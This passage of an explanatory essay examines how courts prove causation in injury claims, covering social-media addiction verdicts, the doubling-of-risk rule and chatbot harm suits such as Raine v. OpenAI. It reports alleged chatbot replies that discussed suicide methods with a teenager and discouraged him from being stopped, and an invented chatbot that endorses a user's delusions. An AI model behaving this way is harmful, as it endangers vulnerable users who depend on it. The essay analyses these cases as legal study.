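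The size of the effect matters much more at that stage. If social media caused the whole 35% rise in persistent sadness in the survey that Christakis cited, the excess fraction among frequent users would be 26%. That would be enough to prove that social media can make teenagers sad. On the simple reading, though, the probability that it caused any one frequent user's sadness would also be 26%, well short of 50%, and some courts would stop the claim because the risk had not doubled.

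Kuhl compared the jury's task to an ordinary employment case. A worker who was wrongly dismissed says she was too depressed to leave the house for six months, and the employer points out that she was also going through a divorce. The jury has to decide how much of the depression came from the dismissal. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault. A jury could hardly judge causation without such evidence, though it can be painful for a plaintiff to hear in open court.

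The parties also disputed whether the plaintiff needs a medical expert at this stage. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) describes an October hearing at which a defence lawyer argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Kuhl asked where the line was between distressed people who see a doctor and those who do not. California juries can award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. A claim over a psychiatric admission is harder, and a claimant would be unwise to attempt one without a psychiatrist's testimony.

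### The first verdict

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a young woman known in court as K.G.M. The companies asked Kuhl to decide her case without a trial, but Kuhl refused in November 2025 (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). K.G.M. had testified that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. Her mother had testified that she would never have given K.G.M. a phone if she had known of the dangers. Kuhl agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex", but held that this was a reason to have a jury decide them.

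The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing K.G.M.'s harm. California's standard jury instructions describe this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. An optional sentence adds the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

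A jury can apply this test without any figure for relative risk. One of the invented chatbot's 260 patients might be a man with a family history of psychosis who had stopped sleeping. Jurors who read months of conversations in which the chatbot agreed that his neighbours were spying on him might well conclude that it had contributed to his breakdown. They might be right, but he could also be one of the 200 who would have gone to hospital anyway. Under the optional sentence, jurors must consider that possibility. Without that sentence, they could easily assume that because the chatbot visibly contributed to the breakdown, it was also necessary for it.

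On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google liable, a rare verdict against large Silicon Valley companies (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Daily Journal reports that the jury found design features had substantially contributed to K.G.M.'s mental health struggles. She received $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

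The verdict shows that a claimant can win a case about a common condition with many other causes, once the court allows the experts on general causation to testify. But one Los Angeles jury reached it on the evidence about one young woman, so it does not settle the science or bind juries in other cases.

### The cases since

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026) reported that the four companies faced more than 3,000 individual complaints in July 2026.

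The second plaintiff, a boy from Florida known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap on confidential terms. Meta refused to settle, and he dropped his claim against it days before jury selection. Meta said it had paid him nothing. Lawyers who spoke to the Daily Journal thought the first two outcomes reflected tactics more than how the remaining cases would end.

The claims of two more teenagers, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois, were due to be tried together in November 2026, but all four companies settled before the trial. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled last. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes a critic of Snap who believes the company feared what its internal documents would reveal.

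The federal cases have also produced settlements. The first test case by a school district, Breathitt County, settled before trial for $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. The companies had picked that case to go first. In the separate suit by state governments, a federal judge mostly refused to decide the claims without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The judge later approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states.

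Of the four young people whose cases came up for trial in Los Angeles, only K.G.M. got a verdict. The other three outcomes are hard to interpret, because a company may settle because of embarrassing documents even if it thinks the evidence on causation is weak, and a plaintiff may drop a sound claim to avoid weeks of questions about their private life.

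## Testing whether the risk more than doubled

The jury in K.G.M.'s case did not need a figure for relative risk. Other courts have asked for one, usually one above 2, which means that the exposure more than doubled the risk. In a court with that threshold, all 260 claims against the maker of the invented chatbot would fail if the claimants' only evidence were a relative risk of 1.3.

### Why the line falls at two

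The rule comes from the excess fraction. If r is the risk without the exposure, the risk with it is RR × r, and the excess makes up this share of the exposed cases:

(RR × r − r) ÷ (RR × r) = 1 − 1 ÷ RR

The background risk cancels out, so only the relative risk matters. The share is above 50% only if 1 ÷ RR is below one half, so RR must be above 2. At exactly 2, the evidence is evenly balanced and the claimant loses.

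A court that uses the rule goes from the group to the individual by treating the claimant as a random pick from all the exposed patients and taking the group's share as her probability of causation. Green and colleagues note that some statisticians resist this step. If 60% of the balls in a box are blue and someone hides one behind a screen, a strict statistician won't say that the hidden ball has a 60% chance of being blue, because it either is or isn't. But a court has to decide the claimant's case anyway, and the group's share is a sensible basis if the court knows nothing else about her.

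The figure of 23% is right for one of the chatbot's claimants only under four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail | What that does to the 23% |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is unbiased | Distressed people were more likely to use the chatbot | Makes it too high |
| The claimant is typical of the people studied | She used the chatbot for six hours a day, and most users for ten minutes | Probably makes it too low for her |
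| The chatbot prevented no admissions | Some users calmed down after a late-night conversation and stayed out of hospital | Makes it too low |
| The chatbot hastened no admissions | Some patients went to hospital in March instead of July | Makes it too low |

To rely on a study's relative risk, a claimant must have had a dose similar to that of the people studied. In 2007, a federal court hearing litigation over the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex did not let an expert apply the relative risk found in patients on one dose to patients who had taken half that dose.

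Other causes matter too, because two exposures can multiply each other's effects. Green and colleagues put the relative risk of lung cancer at about 10 for smoking, about 5 for asbestos, and 50 to 60 for both together. If the combined figure is 50, then of every 50 cancers among asbestos workers who smoke, about 10 would have happened with smoking alone and 5 with asbestos alone. Asbestos therefore made the difference in 40 of them (80%) and smoking in 45 (90%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because most of these cancers needed both causes. Similarly, if a chatbot were dangerous mainly to people who had stopped sleeping, a study of users who slept well would understate the risk to a claimant who hadn't slept for a week.

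### Courts that ask for a doubling

One early use of the rule helped claimants, because it let them win with only statistical evidence. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a defence-side legal blog's list of rulings, quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982). The court reasoned that if vaccinated people had more than twice the usual risk at a given interval after the injection, the vaccine had probably caused any one case that appeared then.

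Sulyok's *Managing Uncertain Causation in Toxic Exposure Cases* finds that the European Court of Human Rights consistently refused to rely on statistical evidence in more than two decades of environmental cases. Almost no applicant proved a violation by showing that pollution had damaged their health.

The judge in the Agent Orange case used the rule against claimants. He accepted that a government agency may ban a substance on a very low probability that it does harm. But a court has to find a probability above 50%, so veterans who relied on population studies alone would need studies showing that exposure at least doubled the rate of their disease.

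The best-known version of this test comes from *Daubert*. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 1993. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit required the families to show that mothers who took Bendectin, the morning-sickness drug, were more than twice as likely to have a child with limb defects. None of the families' experts claimed that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The court accepted that a smaller increase in risk might be enough when combined with other evidence about the individual.

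In *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case, the Texas Supreme Court also required a doubling of the risk, and it overturned a jury's verdict for a girl born with missing fingers. But it did not treat a relative risk above 2 as sufficient by itself. A claimant also has to resemble the people in the studies, and one result is not enough if other studies do not show the same result.

In the English case *XYZ v. Schering* (2002), women who had developed blood clots on newer contraceptive pills sued the manufacturers. They compared the newer pills with older ones, not with taking no pill, which made the relative risk smaller. Both sides accepted that the women could win only if the relative risk was above 2. After hearing lengthy expert evidence, the judge put it at about 1.7, so the claim failed. On his figure, about 41% of the clots among women on the newer pills would not have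 happened on the older ones.

| Case | Exposure and harm | Relative risk at issue | Excess fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Daubert* (Ninth Circuit, 1995) | Bendectin and limb defects | No expert put it above 2 | Not above 50% | Claimants lost |
| *Havner* (Texas, 1997) | Bendectin and limb defects | No reliable evidence that it was above 2 | Not above 50% | Claimants lost |
| *Allison v. McGhan* (Eleventh Circuit, 1999) | Breast implants and a marker of disease | 1.24 | 19% | Expert excluded |
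| *XYZ v. Schering* (England, 2002) | Newer contraceptive pills and blood clots | About 1.7 | 41% | Claimants lost |
| *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (UK Supreme Court, 2011) | Asbestos at work and mesothelioma | 1.18 | 15% | Claimant won |

Evidence that the risk doubled can also help a claimant on appeal. In *Theofanis v. Sarrafi* (2003), the claimant was awarded nothing, even though experts had put the relative risk from a negligent act at between 2 and 3. An Illinois appeal court ordered a new trial.

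### Courts that refuse a fixed line

The claimant in *Sienkiewicz* won with the smallest relative risk in the table. Her mother was exposed to asbestos while working in a factory's office and later died of mesothelioma. The trial judge found that the factory had added 18% to her mother's existing risk from asbestos in the general environment, and he dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. The Supreme Court held that the claimant did not need to show a doubling, because of a special British rule for mesothelioma from *Fairchild*. The justices left the question more open for other diseases. Lord Phillips had no objection in principle to the doubling rule, but several of his colleagues were wary of deciding a claim on statistics alone.

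American courts disagree about whether claimants must show a doubled risk, and the same court sometimes gives different answers in different cases. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had required people who had lived near the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State to each show a dose of radiation large enough to double the risk. The appeals court explained that its Bendectin ruling concerned a drug nobody had shown to cause birth defects, whereas everyone accepted that radiation can cause cancer. If other courts accept that distinction, claimants against a chatbot's maker might not need to show a doubled risk once they have established general causation by other means.

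Tennessee's highest court held in 1997 that a doubling of the risk is relevant but not required. A Texas appeal court found in 1998, a year after *Havner*, that toxic tort claimants need no reliable evidence of a relative risk of 2 or more. Green and colleagues cite a federal judge in New Jersey who weighed a relative risk of 2 along with the other evidence and did not treat it as a "password" that settles the matter. They also cite a 2001 survey that found considerable disagreement about the rule but no clear difference in outcomes between federal and state courts.

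In section 28, comment c, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, the American Law Institute accepts that a relative risk above 2 gives a jury enough to find for the claimant, provided that the effect is genuine and the estimate reasonably reliable. But it calls any fixed requirement of a doubling "usually inappropriate". A smaller increase can be enough if the claimant had a larger dose than the people studied or can rule out other known causes. The same considerations can also work against a claimant, so a relative risk above 2 may not be enough.

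The scientific manual for American judges also now states the rule more cautiously. Its first edition, in 1994, called a relative risk above 2.0 "the threshold" for concluding that an agent had probably caused a disease, and the court in *Allison* relied on that edition. In the third edition, Green and colleagues present the doubling rule as the reasoning of some courts and list its assumptions.

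The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* came out on 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. Its epidemiology chapter has four authors, three of them new, but Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* finds that the chapter keeps a lot from the third edition. In another chapter, *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025) tell experts to consider what else could have caused the claimant's disease, and point out that almost every disease has some background causes, such as ageing.

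### What if the chatbot also keeps people out of hospital?

Sanders, Faigman and colleagues point out in *Differential Etiology* that scientists mostly study the effects of causes. A court has to decide what caused an effect that has already happened, usually from the same group data that scientists use.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins made the main technical objection in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000). The excess is the number of cases the exposure caused minus the number it prevented, so the excess fraction is lower than the probability of causation whenever the exposure prevented some cases. A court that treats the two as equal may reject claims from people whose injuries the exposure probably caused.

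Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, worked out how far apart the two figures can be in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). Let p₁ be the risk among exposed people and p₀ the risk among unexposed people, with no confounding. The probability of causation, averaged over the exposed cases, lies between these limits:

Lower limit = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 0 if that is negative

Upper limit = (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 100% if that is smaller

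For 260 admissions per million against 200, the lower limit is 60 ÷ 260, or 23%. The upper formula gives 0.9998 ÷ 0.00026, which is far more than 1, so the upper limit is 100%. Everything in between fits the same data:

| Admissions prevented | Admissions caused | Admissions observed | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 260 | 23% |
| 40 | 100 | 260 | 38% |
| 71 | 131 | 260 | 50.4% |
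| 200 | 260 | 260 | 100% |

In the last row, the chatbot prevents all 200 of the original admissions and puts 260 different people in hospital. That is very hard to believe, but comparing the two totals cannot rule it out. A larger study would not help, because these limits already assume that the totals are exact. The answer falls to 23% only if we assume that the chatbot prevents no admissions.

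The assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, since some people seem to benefit from using one. But the claimants would need the chatbot to have prevented at least 71 of the 200 background admissions, more than a third, and the trials of well-being apps found no effect that large. The objection matters much more when the relative risk is just below two. With 380 admissions against 200, the relative risk is 1.9 and the excess fraction is 47%, so 11 prevented admissions would raise the probability above 50%.

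The objection does not change the result when the relative risk is more than 2. The lower limit on the probability of causation is then already above 50%, and any prevented cases only raise the probability. A properly measured relative risk above 2 is therefore good evidence for a typical claimant, whereas a relative risk of 1.3 leaves the question open.

The defence can reply that the claimant has the burden of proof, and that a range from 23% to 100% does not show that the probability of causation is above 50%. She also cannot take the midpoint, about 62%, because there is no reason to assume that the high values are as likely as the low ones. Tortini's *The American Public Health Association – Lawsuit Industry Affiliate* (2026) accepts that experts can often establish general causation with a small relative risk, but argues that attributing one person's harm to the exposure will often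 require a relative risk above 2, or an even larger one.

This reply is right as long as the claimant has only the two totals. The maker still isn't entitled to tell the jury that the probability is 23%, because that figure also depends on an assumption. The maker also weakens its own argument if it advertises the chatbot as good for mental health, because the more crises the chatbot prevents, the more it must have caused to produce the same 260 admissions.

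Better data can narrow the range. Tian and Pearl give an invented example in which a drug trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 people who take the drug and 14 per 1,000 who don't, a relative risk of only 1.14. Outside the trial, 2,000 similar people choose whether to take it. Of the 1,000 who do, 2 die, and of the 1,000 who don't, 28 die.

According to the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would die if nobody took the drug. All 28 of those deaths were among people who did not take it. Nobody who took the drug would have died without it, so it caused both deaths in that group, and the probability of causation is 100%.

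Few real cases will give such a clear result, and small errors in the counts would change the answer. But a developer would have both kinds of data if it ran a holdout trial and also recorded what people did when they could choose freely.

### Admissions that come sooner

A chatbot could also bring forward a breakdown that would have happened later. Sulyok quotes Greenland's definition, under which an exposure contributes to a disease if, without it, the disease would have come later or not at all. On that definition, a patient has a valid complaint if the chatbot put them in hospital in March instead of July, even though a study that counts admissions over the whole year would find the same number with or without the chatbot.

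Suppose that the invented chatbot gives nobody a breakdown that they would never have had. It brings every admission forward by 3.6 months, or to the first day of use if the admission was due sooner than that. The first year then includes the 200 admissions that were due in that year and another 60 that were due early in the next:

200 + 200 × (3.6 ÷ 12) = 260

The relative risk is still 1.3 and the excess fraction still 23%, but the chatbot affected the timing of all 260 admissions. The second year has 200 admissions again, because 60 moved from it into the first year and 60 moved into it from the third. A study of the second year would find a relative risk of 1.0 and might clear the chatbot completely.

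Green and colleagues warn that, for most chronic diseases of adulthood, population studies can't distinguish new cases from cases that the exposure only hastened. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) argues that this doesn't undermine the doubling rule, because researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for each period after the first exposure. The court in *Cook* similarly considered how long after vaccination the disease appeared.

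This works for some of the patients in the example. The chatbot raises admissions in the first month from about 17 to about 77, because the 60 that were due soonest all happen at once. The relative risk for that month is 4.6, so those patients would pass the test. From the second month on, there are about 17 admissions a month with or without the chatbot, so the relative risk is 1.0, even though each of those patients also went to hospital 3.6 months early. Analyzing separate time periods reveals a sudden burst of hastened cases but misses hastening at a steady rate.

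A claimant whose harm was only hastened also recovers less. Green and colleagues note that a defendant who brings on chronic back pain early owes less than one who causes a lifetime of it. Someone who would have had the same breakdown 3.6 months later has lost 3.6 months of health, and the damages may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

Everyone dies eventually, so the lifetime relative risk of death is 1 for every exposure, however dangerous. But an exposure that makes someone die earlier can cause an enormous loss. If a chatbot contributed to the suicide of a teenager who would otherwise have lived to 80, no court would treat the death as only a change in timing.

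### What the average hides about heavy users

A relative risk of 1.3 is an average over a million people who used the chatbot in very different ways. Suppose that a tenth of them were heavy users and that all the harm fell on that group:

| | Users | Expected | Observed | Relative risk | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100,000 | 20 | 80 | 4.0 | 75% |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 180 | 180 | 1.0 | 0% |
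| All users | 1,000,000 | 200 | 260 | 1.3 | 23% |

Under the doubling rule, the 80 heavy users now win and the other 180 patients lose. The maker pays for 20 admissions it did not cause, but it now also pays for the 60 it did cause. The number of wrong results falls from 60 to 20. The only new information needed is how much each person used the chatbot, which the maker already has in its logs.

Green and colleagues quote a similar calculation by other researchers, in which a relative risk of 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk for a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. They also quote two epidemiologists who say that we assign everyone the average risk only because we don't know what makes some people more vulnerable.

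The split works only if heavy users would otherwise have been as healthy as everyone else, and they may well not have been. Suppose distressed people use the chatbot more, so that 40 heavy users, rather than 20, would have gone to hospital without it. With the same 80 observed admissions, their relative risk is 2.0 and their excess fraction is exactly 50%, so all 80 claimants lose. A claimant who relies on a subgroup therefore needs the background rate for that subgroup, not for the whole population.

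Smaller groups also make the estimate less certain. If researchers compared the 100,000 heavy users with 100,000 similar people who did not use the chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would run from about 2.5 to 6.5, which is entirely above 2. With 10,000 people in each group, they would expect 8 admissions against 2. The relative risk would still be 4, but the interval would run from about 0.8 to 19. A lawyer who tries enough small groups will eventually find one with a high relative risk by chance, so it matters whether the researchers chose the groups before they saw the results.

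Averaging across groups can also create a difference that exists in none of them. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025) gives the example of a university that admits 44% of the men who apply and 33% of the women. Its engineering college admits half of the applicants of each sex, and its business college admits a quarter of each. Women do worse overall only because most of them apply to the business college. Similarly, the harmless chatbot looked dangerous because it attracted distressed users.

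### Harms that are too common to double

Psychiatric admissions are rare enough for their rate to double many times over, but job rejections are usually too common for that. If 95% of applicants would be rejected anyway, even software that rejected everyone would produce a relative risk of only 100 ÷ 95, or about 1.05.

Kaye and Stern use selection rates of 5% for men and 1% for women to show how much the comparison depends on whether we count selections or rejections. Women have only a fifth of the men's chance of selection, but their risk of rejection is only 1.04 times as high (99 ÷ 95). Suppose a hiring program produced these rates, and would have shortlisted women at the men's rate if it had worked fairly. On a simple count, 4 of every 99 women it rejected would have made the shortlist, an excess fraction of 4%.

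Greenland and Robins's objection hardly helps these women. Only 5 women in every 100 would have made the shortlist under the fair program, so Tian and Pearl's upper limit is 5 ÷ 99, or about 5%. The range is 4% to 5%, compared with 23% to 100% for the chatbot. A woman who knows only these rates cannot show that she would probably have made the shortlist under the fair program, even though the program actually used cut women's chances by four-fifths.

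American discrimination law has a different test for this situation. Kaye and Stern explain that federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Here the ratio is 20%. The agencies can ask the employer to justify the program without first working out which of the rejected women would have made the shortlist.

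## Using evidence about the individual claimant

Each of the invented chatbot's 260 patients starts with a 23% probability that the chatbot caused the admission, but a court usually knows more about the individual patient. One may have stopped taking her medication a week before her admission, which would lower the probability. Another may have spent the week before his admission reading messages in which the chatbot agreed that his neighbours were spying on him, which would raise it. A claimant who starts at 23% needs evidence that raises the probability a long way.

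### Ruling out the other causes

In drug and chemical cases, the claimant's doctor usually supplies these facts through differential etiology. The doctor lists the plausible causes of the patient's illness and eliminates them until one is clearly the most likely. The name comes from differential diagnosis, in which a doctor works out which illness a patient has. Doctors have much more practice at diagnosing illnesses than at finding their causes, because they can often treat a psychotic episode without knowing what caused it.

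American courts generally accept the method if the doctor takes two steps properly. First, the doctor needs reliable evidence that the product can cause the illness before listing it as a possible cause. The experts in *Glastetter*, the case about a stroke after taking a drug to stop breast milk, failed at this step. Second, the doctor must address the other possible causes, but not every remote one. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, cites a 2003 federal ruling that the claimant must rule out the alternatives that the defendant shows to be plausible.

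In *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), a factory worker blamed his sinus disease on talc from the rubber gaskets he handled. His doctor had considered other causes, and the disease improved when he stayed away from work and got worse when he returned. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favor, although he had no population study.

Ruling out other possible causes works badly when most cases of a condition have no known cause, because a doctor can't rule out a cause that nobody has identified. Green and colleagues give most birth defects as an example. In *Milward v. Rust-Oleum* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed benzene for a man's leukaemia, partly because most cases of that type of leukaemia are unexplained.

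How much the method helps the chatbot's patients depends on how many of the 200 background admissions have a recognised cause, such as drug use or stopping medication. Suppose that none of the 60 patients harmed by the chatbot had such a cause, and that a doctor correctly sets aside everyone who did:

| Background admissions with no known cause | Patients left after ruling out | Caused by the chatbot | Probability of causation |
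|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 80 | 140 | 60 | 43% |
| 180 | 240 | 60 | 25% |

Ruling out every known cause raises the probability that the AI caused a patient's admission above 50% only if fewer than 60 of the background admissions are unexplained. This approach is difficult in psychiatry because many first episodes have no clear trigger and most known risk factors are also common among people who stay well.

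The method also treats causes as alternatives when they may have acted together. If lack of sleep and a chatbot were both needed to cause a man's breakdown, a doctor who blames the lack of sleep and rules out the chatbot is mistaken.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule combines the group figure with evidence about one person. It is easiest to use with odds. Among the 260 patients, the odds that the chatbot caused an admission are 60 to 200, or 0.3. For each piece of evidence, we multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often we would see that evidence if the chatbot caused the admission, divided by how often we would see it if the chatbot did not.

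Suppose a patient's transcript shows that the chatbot suggested her central delusion before she had mentioned anything like it. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that this is true of 50% of the admissions the chatbot caused and 10% of the others.

Likelihood ratio = 50% ÷ 10% = 5

New odds = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

Probability of causation = 1.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 60%

We can check this by counting patients. The transcript would look like this for 30 of the 60 patients whom the chatbot harmed and for 20 of the other 200. So the chatbot would have harmed 30 of the 50 patients with such transcripts, or 60%.

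To get from 23% to above 50%, the likelihood ratio has to be more than 200 ÷ 60, or about 3.3. A lot of evidence that sounds damning falls short of that:

| Evidence (invented figures) | If the chatbot caused the admission | If it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She used the chatbot in the week before admission | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 27% |
| She discussed the delusion with it | 90% | 45% | 2 | 38% |
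| It suggested the delusion first | 50% | 10% | 5 | 60% |

It would be wrong to multiply all three ratios together, which would give 79%. A patient whose chatbot suggested the delusion has almost certainly discussed it too, so the second row adds little to the third. Lawyers who list many troubling facts can easily count the same fact several times.

If courts decided all 260 claims by whether the chatbot suggested the delusion first, 50 patients would win and 210 would lose. The maker would pay for 20 admissions it did not cause, while 30 patients it harmed would get nothing. That makes 50 wrong results, slightly fewer than the 60 if every patient lost, and they would no longer all favor the maker.

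In a real case, the percentages are hard to find. Nobody can sort past patients into those the chatbot harmed and those it didn't, so an expert can't count how often each group has a certain kind of transcript. The best substitute is probably a holdout trial of a safer version, in which researchers compare admissions among people who wrote similar messages and got different replies. Without such data, each side's psychiatrist will offer an educated guess at the likelihood ratio, and the two guesses will differ.

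### What a chatbot leaves behind

People exposed to a chemical often have to reconstruct their exposure from old job records and memory, whereas a chatbot can leave a word-for-word, timestamped record. The log can show whether a delusion appeared before or after the first conversation about it, which bears directly on reverse causation. It can also show whether someone stopped sleeping before the heavy use began or only after the conversations started running late into the night.

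The model version matters because it changes the probability, before considering the transcript, that the model caused the admission. In the earlier example of a model replaced on 1 July, the old model caused 10 of 110 admissions and the new one caused 50 of 150. If the likelihood ratio is 5 in both halves of the year, the same transcript raises the probability to 33% for a patient from the first half and 71% for a patient from the second, so only the second patient would win.

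An expert can also put the patient's messages through the old model again and through a version with a safeguard, then compare the replies. No equivalent test exists for a chemical in a patient's body. Replies usually vary at random, so one run of each model proves little. Suppose the expert runs a crucial message through each model 1,000 times, and the old model endorses the delusion 700 times while the version with the safeguard does so 50 times. This is good evidence that the harmful reply was not a rare chance output and that the safeguard would probably have prevented it.

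It does not show what the patient would have done after a better reply. He might have calmed down, or he might have closed the app and gone on believing that his neighbours were spying on him. If there is a 95% chance that the safer version would have replied well, and a psychiatrist puts his chance of then staying out of hospital at 40%, the probability that the missing safeguard made the difference is:

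0.95 × 0.40 = 38%

Even a perfect re-run would raise this only to 40%. For the claimant to win, the psychiatrist's figure has to be above about 53%.

A re-run also becomes less reliable as the conversation goes on. Once the safer model gives a different reply, the patient's next recorded message no longer answers it. The expert can stop there, write new messages for the patient, or have another model imitate him. But the result of an imitation depends on how the imitated patient behaves, since the safer model will look useless if he keeps insisting on the delusion and will seem to cure him if he accepts good advice.

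Besides the visible conversation, the expert needs the exact model, its hidden instructions, any safety filters and whatever the chatbot had stored from earlier chats. If the user deleted the conversations, or the company routinely did so, the expert may have nothing to enter into the model. If the company has retired the model and not kept a working copy, the expert can still test the safer version but has nothing to compare it with, because a later model with a similar name is a poor replacement.

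American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, and in serious cases may tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party. That duty normally begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, so a claimant's lawyer should write to the maker early and ask it to preserve both the account data and the model. European courts will have their own powers to order disclosure.

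### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and their *First Amended Complaint* shows how detailed a case a family can build from chat logs. They say that Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, told it about his anxiety later that autumn, and was discussing methods of suicide with it by January. They quote ChatGPT's replies with dates and, for his last night, times.

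The family also connects the conversations to changes in the product. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

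The rise after February is weaker evidence than it looks, because a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any instructions. The February change also cannot explain the January conversations about methods. OpenAI could check whether other distressed users' conversations increased at the same time. The May 2024 change is better suited to a re-run, since an expert could give the same model Adam's messages under the old and new instructions.

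The exchange that may matter most for causation is one in which, according to the family, Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find out what he was planning and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to let that happen. If the quotation is fair, he was seeking help and the reply discouraged him from getting it. A jury would still have to decide whether his family would have noticed in time, but that is a much narrower question than why he became suicidal.

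OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company's other main point was that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

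OpenAI is right that the court needs the whole record. A few terrible replies among thousands of messages could be typical or exceptional, and only someone who has read the rest can tell. But the earlier risk factors prove less than they seem to. Suppose that 5% of the invented chatbot's users have a psychiatric history and that they account for 100 of the 200 background admissions. What a history says about causation depends on how the chatbot does its harm:

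| How the chatbot does harm | Admissions it causes among users with a history | Probability of causation for those patients |
|---|---|---|
| It harms only people with a history | 60 | 60 ÷ 160 = 38% |
| It raises everyone's risk by 30% | 30 | 30 ÷ 130 = 23% |
| It adds the same small risk for every user | 3 | 3 ÷ 103 = 3% |

A history of illness helps the claimant in the first row, makes no difference in the middle row and is strong evidence for the maker in the last. Tort law also generally requires a careless defendant to take victims as it finds them, so an unusually vulnerable person can still recover damages.

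The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they make it harder to believe that one more crisis-line number would have saved Adam. But the family's main comparison is with a chatbot that refused to continue the conversations, and the referrals are weak evidence of what would have happened then. They may help the family on another point, because they suggest that the system had detected the danger many times.

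Some lawyers think cases like this should fail for a different reason. Techdirt's *Human Problems*, an essay by four law professors, stresses that suicide has no single cause. The professors accept that a chatbot may sometimes pass the but-for test, but expect most claims to fail on proximate cause, the rule that the link between conduct and harm must also be close enough to justify liability. They discuss Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. He had anxiety and depression, slept very little and had access to a gun at home.

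These facts matter, but a defendant can still be legally responsible for a harm that has other causes. The professors' argument is strongest where a general-purpose tool was merely part of someone's life, and weaker where its replies encouraged the act that killed him. Courts have treated words as the cause of a suicide before. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, mentioned in an interview in Psychiatric Times (2026), a young woman was found guilty of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 because she had encouraged a friend to kill himself. The judge relied on the moment when the friend had second thoughts and she told him to go on. Transcripts are most persuasive when they contain a similar exchange.

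No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In February 2026, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with other ChatGPT lawsuits in California over his father's objection, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. The cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

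Four more families and individuals sued OpenAI in October, in the same week as eight state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability and leave the families to rely on negligence.

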